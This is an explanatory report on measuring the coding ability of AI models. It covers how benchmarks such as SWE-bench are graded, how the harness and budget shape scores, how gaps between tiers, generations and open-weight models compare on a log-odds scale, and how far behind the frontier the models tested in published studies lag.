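# Estimating the best performance of code-writing AI models: capability tiers and evaluation set-up

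## What a coding score measures: typical output and best performance

A code model is a language model that people use to write, change or repair software. It takes in text and produces more text one token at a time. A token is a short run of characters, often a word or part of one. Developers set prices and length limits in tokens, but models divide text into tokens differently. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted in *SWE-bench* that the same text comes to 42% more tokens on average for a Llama model than for GPT-4.

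A model by itself only returns text. To let it work on a real program, engineers run it inside a harness, or scaffold, which is software that gives the model instructions and tools such as a command line, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and controls when the run ends. A model running in a harness is called a coding agent, and it can open files, run a program, read the error message and try again over many steps.

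Code models differ widely in strength, and the same model can do well or badly depending on its harness and the inputs it receives. The question "How good is AI at coding?" can therefore refer to at least two things, the code that models ordinarily produce and the best code that any available model can produce under conditions that suit it. People usually answer both versions by quoting a benchmark score, which is the result on a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way.

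### From bug report to hidden tests

SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, shows how such marking works. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. An issue on GitHub is a bug report or feature request, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been accepted, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the accepted change, and kept only the cases where the change made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human programmer's fix is about 33 lines, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

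OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had checked. One task it presents as an example of a clear task comes from sympy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it reads the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The model receives this report and a copy of sympy's source code, and has to edit the code to fix the bug. It does not receive the tests used to judge its fix.

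Once the model stops, the grading program runs two groups of hidden tests on the edited code. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. Here the key line is `assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`, which checks that the function returns the right expression. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, and they catch repairs that break something else. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, so an almost correct repair gets no credit. The repair doesn't have to resemble the human fix, and its readability isn't graded. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved.

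In 2023 the best result that Jimenez and colleagues highlighted was 1.96%, from Anthropic's Claude 2. By 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 80.8% on the checked subset. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites this published figure as the mean of 25 trials. The task sets differ, so the two numbers do not measure progress exactly, but the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of tasks.

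### A score belongs to a model and a set-up together

On SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% in an early harness that looked up relevant text and put it into the prompt, and 28.3% in a later agent system, CodeR. OpenAI drew attention to both scores in its 2024 announcement. The claim "GPT-4 solves 3% of these tasks" would describe its performance in only one harness. Gringras and Salahshoor make the general point that a capability claim that leaves out the set-up applies to only one testing configuration.

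It helps to write this down. Let $m$ be a model and $c$ a set-up, and let $p_i(m,c)$ be the probability that one attempt by $m$ in $c$ solves task $i$. For a benchmark of $N$ tasks the score is

$$S(m,c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(m,c).$$

The probabilities are needed because the same configuration can give different results when rerun on the same task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single run per task therefore gives only a rough estimate of $S$, and METR runs each task six times.

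To know what $S(m,c)$ refers to, a reader needs six things that the evaluator has held fixed:

1. The model: its exact version and settings, including whether its reasoning mode was on. This can be less simple than it sounds. Some requests to Claude Fable 5 trigger a safety refusal, and evaluators either count the refusal as a failure or pass the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded such a hand-over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, so its score describes a mixture of two models.
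2. The context: the instructions, the issue text, and whichever files or documentation the model receives or can look up.
3. The tools, meaning the rest of the harness. The public leaderboard of SWE-bench lists simple agent loops next to systems that generate several solutions and review them, and its maintainers added a separate comparison, Bash Only, for the language models themselves.
4. The budget of tokens, steps, time or money for one attempt.
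5. Feedback: whether the model can run the project's existing tests, what error messages come back, and how many tries it has.
6. The grading, which includes the choice of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses 484 of the 500 tasks because those are the ones it could validate on its own machines.

Epoch AI also overhauled its harness for this benchmark in February 2026, so its January and March scores come from different configurations.

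### The average and the maximum

Typical output is an average of $S$ over the configurations that people actually use or test. If $w(m,c)$ is the share of use that falls to each configuration, and the shares add up to one, then

$$T=\sum_{m,c}w(m,c)\,S(m,c).$$

Frontier performance is a maximum. Let $M$ be the set of available models and $C_B$ the set of set-ups that cost no more than a budget $B$ per attempt:

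$$F(B)=\max_{m\in M,\;c\in C_B}S(m,c).$$

Here is an invented case with two models and two set-ups.

| Configuration | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, single prompt | 20% | $0.05 | 50% |
| Small model, agent harness | 40% | $1 | 20% |
| Large model, single prompt | 35% | $0.50 | 20% |
| Large model, agent harness | 80% | $6 | 10% |

Typical output is 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 35 + 0.1 × 80 = 33%. Frontier performance is 80% with a budget of $6 per attempt and 40% with a limit of $2, where the small model in a good harness beats the large model without one. A frontier performance figure is therefore incomplete without its budget.

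A manager who wants to know the average quality of the code that models now give programmers needs the figure for typical output, 33%, or a version of it weighted by her own company's shares. The figure for best performance, 80%, shows whether AI can do such work at all. It also bears on what will soon be common. Suppose that prices fall and 60% of use moves to the large model in the agent harness, with 10%, 20% and 10% left for the other rows in the order of the table. Typical output then rises to 61.5%, although no model has improved. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) want upper bounds because what works only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread, and firms and governments need time to prepare. They look for such bounds with a few long real-world tasks instead of a large benchmark. They also concede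 that one success under good conditions is little evidence of how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

An estimate of typical output also depends on how much weight each model gets. Weighting models by how often researchers test them can give a different result from weighting them by how often programmers use them, and published studies lean towards models well behind the frontier.

Figures for typical output are scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes close to providing one for a single company. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That average combines very different rates, such as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's researchers are also unusually heavy users, with the median researcher using $2,400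 worth of models a day at list prices. Most programmers have far less to spend, so their average could well be lower.

### Why a measured score is usually a lower bound

Evaluators try only the few set-ups that time and money allow and report the best score, so the model's true maximum is at least that high. Elicitation is the work of finding a set-up in which a model performs as well as it can, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the reported score and the true maximum. GPT-4's score of 2.7% left a gap of at least 25 percentage points, which no one could have known from the score alone.

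Small shortcomings can add up to a large gap. In a stylised calculation by Gringras and Salahshoor, if a test falls short in nine respects and each shortcoming preserves 95% of the model's performance, 0.95⁹ or about 63% remains. At 90% each, 39% remains. They point out that the factors are not really independent, since a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another, so the calculation is an illustration rather than an estimate for any actual test. Under METR's example protocol for capability testing, elicitation is adequate, and testers can stop, when another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the model's results.

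Two kinds of marking error affect whether a score is a useful lower bound on what a model can do. A false failure is a run that fails for a reason other than the ability under test. One SWE-bench task, for example, required the exact wording of a warning message that the issue never mentioned, so a sound repair would almost certainly have failed. False failures leave the bound valid but make it looser, sometimes so loose that it is of little use. A false success is a run that passes although the model did not properly do the task. False successes raise the score, and enough of them will push it above the model's real best performance, so that it is no longer a lower bound.

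Tasks that leak into training data have much the same effect. SWE-bench is built from public GitHub material, and OpenAI thought it likely that large models had been trained on its tasks. A correct answer may therefore be memorized, which would make it a poor guide to whether the model can fix a new bug.

Taking the highest of several scores also brings in luck. If ten set-ups each have an independent 50% chance of solving any task, and each is tried once on the same 100 tasks, the standard error of each score is five points. The best of the ten will score about 58% on average, with the extra eight points due to chance. To avoid this, METR chooses the harness and makes adjustments on a small development set of tasks, then takes the score from a separate, larger test set.

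### Two scales for comparing models

Pass rates on different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Discussions of coding ability often use two measures that put models on a common scale.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated it by timing people on a range of tasks and fitting a curve for a model's chance of success against the human time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

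Human time is a convenient measure of task difficulty but an uneven one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The error bars are also wide, and METR (2026) reports that they have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite gives no reliable values above 16 hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable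 Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that called for judgment than on coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single number per model that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates a capability $C_m$ for each model, and for each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, so that

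$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises beyond that. ARC-AGI, for example, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a fairly steep slope, so a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *FAQ* stresses that only differences between models are meaningful. The formula has terms for the model and the benchmark but none for the set-up, so the index is useful for comparing models but unsuitable for predicting a model's score in a particular harness on a particular budget.

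## How coding ability varies across model tiers

Frontier performance is the best performance of any available model, so estimating it first requires knowing which models are on sale and how much they differ. Each large developer sells several models at once, and a model's tier is its place in that range, from small and cheap to large and expensive. Anthropic charges 80 times as much per token for its top model as for its cheapest. Differences in coding ability are harder to state than differences in price, because a small model can score within a few points of a large one on an old benchmark and fail nearly every task on a newer one.

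### The models on sale in November 2026

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. The prices for Claude Fable 5.2, the two GPT-6.2 models and the four Gemini 4 models come from TecAdmin (2026), a technical blog that took them from the developers' own pages. The others come from Amplifying's *Coding Models Index* (2026), where most were last checked in October.

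| Developer | Model | Input | Output | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | Higher for prompts over 100,000 tokens |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | |
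| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | $2 | $10 | Doubles on 1 December |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | $2 | $10 | Doubles on 1 December |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 | Open weights; August price |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | Open weights |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.30 | $1.20 | Open weights; half price off-peak |
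| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 27B | – | – | Open weights; users run it themselves |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Customers can use closed models only by sending requests to the developer or its partners. A company that is not allowed to send its code to outsiders therefore has fewer models to choose from, and the best one it can use may be weaker than the best one available to others.

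Anthropic also sells Claude Mythos 5.2, but only to a few organisations that it has verified. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Safeguards can block legitimate security requests, so the best available model for security work depends on whether the customer is verified.

### Independent scores and developers' claims

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new top models between 9 and 18 November, and independent testing lags behind. Two sets of results cover most of the tiers, though some results are for a model's previous version. The Kotlin programming language project (Kotlin, 2026) tests agents on realistic Kotlin tasks, with a 30-minute limit for each. Most models run in their developer's own harness. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) covers 89 command-line tasks for agents, from training a small model to administering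 a system. Nearly all its entries ran in the same harness, Terminus 2.

| Model | Kotlin: tasks solved | Cost per task | Vals AI: tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73.7% | $2.64 | 85.0% | $3.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | $0.84 | 87.6% | $0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 68.0% | $0.22 | 83.2% | $0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 66.0% | $0.10 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.7% | $3.13 | 87.3% | $1.34 |
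| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.0% | $0.55 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | – | – | 83.2% | $0.37 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 54.3% | $0.02 | 73.0% | $0.03 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 55.0% | $2.23 | 57.7% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.7% | $1.68 | 81.3% | $1.54 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7% | $1.75 | 80.9% | $0.34 |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | 71.5% | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.7% | $0.08 | 74.5% | $0.10 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | – | – | 58.4% | $0.68 |

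The more expensive models did not always score higher. Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 in both tests at less than a third of the cost per task. Argon did worse than Gemini 3.8 Flash, an older and cheaper Google model, but it averaged 27 minutes per Kotlin task, with a limit of 30. The limit probably stopped many of its runs before they finished, so its score may be a poor measure of what it can do with more time.

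A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. At a promotional rate, Gemini 3.8 Flash costs less than a fifth as much per token as Opus 5.5. But it cost twice as much on the average Kotlin task because it used about 14 million tokens, ten times as many as Opus 5.5.

For the November releases, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* gives independent figures on a harder set of 66 tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, comes first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Each task is worth 1.5 points, so about two tasks separate first place from third. The standard error of each score is about six points, which is too large to name a winner with confidence. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same tasks but updates the verifiers, the programs that mark the results, so its scores shouldn't be compared directly with those from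 4.0.

Many of the other figures come from the developers themselves. FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI company Cognition, has 132 tasks in real open-source projects and tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology site, Anthropic published scores on it of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 45.5% for Opus 5.5, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. That comparison uses the older OpenAI model because GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days later. TecAdmin reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Sol trails Astra by no more than half a point on this benchmark, at roughly 20% of the cost. Google claims 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1 for Hydrogen, its cheapest Gemini 4 model.

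Developers' claims are often somewhat higher than outsiders' results, though not always. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compared the two on 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4, and CAIS got 54.7% using OpenAI's own harness, Codex. Anthropic had reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, and CAIS got 56.7%.

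### When a benchmark is too easy or too hard

In the Vals AI results, 27 of the 76 entries scored between 70% and 88%, at costs from two cents to three dollars a task. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash solved 76.4% of tasks at two cents each. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's July family, scored 79.0%, while the larger GPT-5.6 Terra scored 77.5%. From these figures alone, a reader could conclude that tier hardly matters for coding.

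The Terminal-Bench team found the same crowding and responded with version 3.0, a set of 74 harder tasks. The team ran several models on both versions, mostly in their developers' own harnesses.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
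| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

Fable 5 leads Luna by 8 points on the older tasks and by almost 20 on the newer ones, where it solves more than twice as many tasks as Luna. Terra's lead over Luna also becomes clear on the newer tasks.

These figures come from different runs than Vals AI's. Vals AI recorded 69.7% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on version 2.1, nine points lower than the Terminal-Bench team's result for the same model and harness, so comparisons between tiers are safest within one set of results.

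When preparing version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team counted a task as saturated only if models of every class in every family of the latest generation solved it five times out of five. Only two of the 74 tasks qualified, and the team removed them. A benchmark stops separating models long before all its tasks are saturated, since a suite on which every model scores 75% to 85% may contain just a few tasks that tell them apart.

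Very hard tasks can make the gap in points between models look smaller. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* gave results for three subsets of the benchmark's first version. On Extended, the easiest, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% and Kimi K2.6, then the best open-weight model, scored 37%. On Main the scores were 34.3% and 16%, and on Diamond, the hardest, they were 13.4% and 3.8%. The gap was about 15 points on Extended, 18 on Main and under 10 on Diamond, but the ratio of Opus's score to Kimi's rose from 1.4 to 2.1 and then 3.5.

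### Ability minus difficulty

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index explains most of this. Apply it to single tasks with the slope set to one, and the probability that model $m$ solves task $i$ depends only on the difference between the model's ability $\theta_m$ and the task's difficulty $d_i$:

$$p_i(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-d_i)}}.$$

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and taking their logarithm leaves the plain difference:

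$$\ln\frac{p_i(m)}{1-p_i(m)}=\theta_m-d_i.$$

Subtracting one model's log-odds of success from another's on the same task cancels the task's difficulty and leaves the difference in ability, $\theta_1-\theta_2$. A lead in ability should therefore be the same number of log-odds on easy and hard tasks, though it varies a great deal in percentage points. For example, a model that leads another by 2 log-odds should have a success rate of about 88% on a task where the weaker model's is 50%, but only about 7% where the weaker model's is 1%.

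| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 9 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 5% | 28% | 23 |
| 1% | 7% | 6 |

The gap in points is widest when the difficulty of the tasks lies halfway between the two abilities, and it closes towards both ends.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), which mainly compares harnesses, reports scores for seven models on SWE-bench Verified, split by difficulty. One part has the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a person at least an hour, and the other has 447 easier tasks, of which 445 could count towards a score. The weakest model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model that Liu and Han ran on their own machines, and the strongest was Claude Opus 5.5. Both ran in the same harness, Claude Code.

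| | Easier tasks | Hardest 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 36.3 of 45, or 80.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 10.5 of 45, or 23.3% |
| Gap in points | 25.4 | 57.4 |
| Log-odds, Opus 5.5 | 2.97 | 1.43 |
| Log-odds, Qwen | 0.83 | −1.19 |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.13 | 2.62 |

The counts on the hard tasks are averages over repeated runs. The first log-odds figure is the natural logarithm of 19.4, which is 95.1 divided by the remaining 4.9. From the easier to the harder tasks, the gap in points more than doubles, while the gap in log-odds rises by less than a quarter. Adding the log-odds gap on the easier tasks, 2.13, to Qwen's −1.19 on the hard tasks and converting the sum to a probability gives a prediction of about 32 solved tasks for Opus 5.5, which solved 36.

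On the easier tasks, Opus 5.5's 95.1% covers the 391 tasks it finished in all three harnesses, while Qwen's 69.7% covers 445. The tasks ran in random order, so the 391 should be a fair sample. In Claude Code alone, Opus 5.5 finished all 447 and passed 422 (94.4%), which would make the gap between the models 2.0 log-odds.

The remaining difference of about 0.5 log-odds may be due to chance. With only 45 hard tasks, its standard error is about 0.6 by a rough calculation. The other two harnesses show the same pattern, with 1.7 against 2.3 log-odds in mini-SWE-agent and 2.0 against 2.8 in OpenCode, but this is weak confirmation because all three used the same 45 tasks.

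There are also reasons to expect the log-odds gap between models to shrink on an easy, mixed set of tasks. Averaging over tasks of very different difficulty reduces it. For example, suppose two models have abilities of 3 and 1, and half the tasks in a benchmark have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 4. The true gap is 2 log-odds, but the models score 61% and 39%, a gap of only 0.9. Faulty tests that reject correct repairs also reduce the gap, because they lower the log-odds most for the model with few other failures.

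Comparing the Terminal-Bench results also requires the slope. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is 0.32 log-odds on version 2.1 and 0.65 on version 3.0, and its leads over Sonnet 5 and Luna also roughly double. Version 3.0 is harder for all the models, and it also separates them about twice as sharply for a given difference in ability, perhaps because more of the failures left on the old version came from bad tasks or bad luck. So no single conversion turns a gap on one benchmark into a gap on another, though log-odds are a much better starting point than percentage points.

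Benchmarks on which the best models score near 50% are the most informative for estimating frontier performance. They are less representative of typical output, since much everyday programming resembles easier tasks, on which a cheap model may score only a few points below the best models.

### Tiers, generations and open weights

Coding ability varies between tiers of one model family, between generations, and between closed and open-weight models. These gaps differ in size, and each matters for a different decision, but people often confuse them.

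Within a model family, tiers can differ much less in performance on a moderately hard benchmark than in price. Opus 5.5 solved 75.3% of the Kotlin tasks and Haiku 5.5 solved 66.0%, but Opus cost eight times as much per task. The gap was wider for OpenAI's models, with GPT-6 Astra solving 70.7% and GPT-6 Luna 54.3%. On hard tasks, the lower tiers do much worse relative to the top tier. On Terminal-Bench's set of 70 scientific research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 22.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna 3.3%.

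The harness can also account for part of the gap between models in the same family. In the SWE-Bench Pro tests by CAIS, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, by 13 points in the general-purpose harness Terminus 2 but by less than 3 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The small model gained far more from Codex, so an evaluator who tried only Terminus 2 would have overestimated the gap between the tiers.

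New model generations follow one another quickly. In the Vals AI results, Claude Sonnet rose from 57.3% in version 4.6 to 74.5% in version 5 and 83.2% in version 5.5. The step from version 5 to 5.5 took three months and added about 0.5 log-odds, while moving up a tier from Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5.5 adds less than 0.4.

A lower tier of a new generation can match the top tier of the last one. Sonnet 5.5, from late September, scored 83.2% at $0.63 a task, while Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model in June, scored 80.5% at $1.43. GPT-6 Sol came within three points of GPT-5.6 Sol at about a third of the cost. Although both are called Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol was the top model in its family, while GPT-6 Sol ranks below Astra.

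All of that evidence comes from a benchmark that no longer separates strong models well. On harder tasks, the older top tier kept its lead. Sonnet 5 solved 14.6% of Terminal-Bench 3.0, while Opus 4.8, from the previous generation, solved 21.1%. The developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026) found a similar order in a test of 17 models, with 70% for Sonnet 5 and 79% for Opus 4.8. Google's claim for Hydrogen, if it holds up, would be a much larger jump, because the company reports only 18.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same tasks. A new version can also be weaker. GPT-6 Luna costs about half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Luna did, and it scored six points lower in the Vals AI results.

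The gap between open and closed models is usually measured as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a given level and an open-weight model matching it. Release dates from Amplifying and scores from Vals AI give a rough estimate. Kimi K3, released on 16 July, scored 80.9%. The first closed model to do as well was GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier, though Fable 5 had come within half a point in June. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released on 10 September, scored 74.5%, a level GPT-5.5 had already passed in April. The lag is thus between one week and four and a half months, depending on the open model.

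This calculation makes open models look stronger than they are because it uses a benchmark on which all the models score near the top. On the scientific tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.3, solved 8.1%, compared with 10.5% for Opus 4.8, which was no longer Anthropic's best model, and 30.0% for Opus 5. Revelo's *Code Index*, which uses private tasks that models can't have seen in training, gives an intermediate result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 38.9 on it, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 35.6 but well behind Opus 5 with 48.3. In a September comparison by Artificial Analysis that covered coding and other work, the two leading closed models scored 53 points and GLM-5.3 Flash, the third-strongest open model, scored 42.

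Kimi K3.1 Pro's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 may mean that open models have caught up with closed ones on hard command-line tasks. That depends on whether Moonshot AI publishes the model's weights, as it did for Kimi K3, and on whether the result holds on other benchmarks. Other Chinese developers have become slower to publish weights. Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max only through its own service, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 as a closed model but plans to release the weights after further safety testing. The gap between American and Chinese developers can therefore shrink even as open models fall further behind closed ones.

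### What a single index hides

Most summaries of coding ability give each model a single score. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* describes one such score, the Coding Agent Index, as an equally weighted average of three benchmarks: the company's own version of FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, which consists of 124 technical questions about code. Each agent tries every task three times. Because Terminal-Bench has half as many tasks as FrontierCode, each of its tasks counts twice as much towards the index. Artificial Analysis notes in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* that agents perform differently on questions, repairs and command-line work, and it also publishes the separate scores.

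The order of models changes from one kind of work to another. Five models appear in the Ruby on Rails test, the Vals AI results and Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which takes its tasks from companies' private code.

| Model | Ruby on Rails | Vals AI (command line) | Specific Labs (company code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 85.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 80.9% | 18.8% |
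| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 85.8% | 16.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 83% | 78.3% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 79% | 71.5% | 28.8% |

GLM-5.3 is last of the five on the first two tests and second on company code. GPT-5.6 Sol leads on the command line and comes last on company code. Some of these differences are noise, since the Real-SWE figures rest on ten tasks, which each agent tried eight times, and the Rails developers warn that they did few runs. Specific Labs also ran each model in a different harness from the one Vals AI used, usually the model developer's own, so the tests differ in set-up as well as in the kind of work.

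Even so, an average can understate what the available models can do together. Suppose one agent scores 80, 60 and 40 on the three kinds of task in an index, and another scores 40, 60 and 80. Both average 60, so the best index score is 60. A team that used the first agent for the first kind of task and the second agent for the third would score 80, 60 and 80, an average of about 73. Taking the best model for each kind of task can only raise the estimate of frontier performance or leave it unchanged, provided the evaluator chooses the models using different tasks from those used for the final score.

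## Which models published studies test

The scores in the previous section come mostly from companies and benchmark teams, which add new models soon after release. Academic papers take longer to include them, and many readers rely on these papers for an independent view of what AI can do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the models in such papers trail the best ones available, covering medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

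Two researchers searched OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, for papers with terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" or "Claude" in the title, and found 112,303 dated from January 2022 to April 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an AI model, read the titles and abstracts, selected the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result, and extracted the details. It also read the full text of 4,766 papers. The researchers labelled a sample by hand and used 231 of those papers to check the AI's labels.

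For each paper they took the best model it tested, as ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and compared it with the best model on sale at the time of the test. If $P$ is the set of models in the paper and $M_t$ the set of models available on the test date $t$, the gap is

$$g=\max_{m\in M_t}C_m-\max_{m\in P}C_m,$$

where $C_m$ is a model's ECI score. If the best model in a paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 142.0, and the best one available was Claude Opus 4.5, at 149.9, the gap is 7.9 points.

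Gringras and Salahshoor divide the shortfall into three components. Temporal lag arises when better models come out between the tested model's release and the test. Tier lag arises when researchers test a weaker model although its developer already sells a stronger one from the same family. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus came out on the same day, and Opus was clearly better. The third component is unreported settings, such as whether reasoning was on or which tools the model had. The ECI gap can't capture these, so Gringras and Salahshoor counted how many papers report each setting.

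### How far behind the tested models are

The median gap was 10.45 ECI points across the 12,668 papers that could be scored. In the earlier ARC-AGI example, a 10-point gap was the difference between scoring 25% and 72%. About one paper in six tested a model as good as the best available.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test date, which most papers don't give. Where it was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap falls to 3.83 points if they assume a year instead, and rises to 14.84 if they assume no delay.

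The median gap is 3.52 points in the 746 papers that state a date and could be scored. This figure needs no assumption about dates, but these papers may be unusual, since authors who report their methods carefully may also choose newer models. The figure is close to the result for a one-year delay. If a year is typical, the 180-day assumption overstates how outdated the models were at the time of testing. A reader on publication day still faces the larger gap, because the best models have improved since then.

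The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. The median gap stayed positive under every assumption about dates, in every field, and on two other scales of model ability. One of those scales, Chatbot Arena, ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers.

Vague model names add to the uncertainty. Many papers name only "ChatGPT", a product that has run on a series of models. Gringras and Salahshoor count such papers as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest plausible choice. When they instead assign a model by date, the median gap drops to 9.01 points.

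The gap has also widened, by 4.07 points per publication year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, while the models in published studies improved at roughly two thirds of that pace. The exact figures are uncertain. The estimated widening falls as low as 1.83 points a year depending on the assumed dates, and an earlier version of the audit gave 5.53 points a year and a median gap of 10.85. In the first quarter of 2026, the best model in a paper was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

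The figure for tier lag is the weakest of the main results. In 4,014 papers, the tested model had a stronger sibling that was released within 90 days of it and was already on sale at the time of the test. The median gap between the two was 12.63 points. But 2,588 of these papers, almost two thirds, involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Because that pair accounts for more than half of the values, the median is the gap between those two models.

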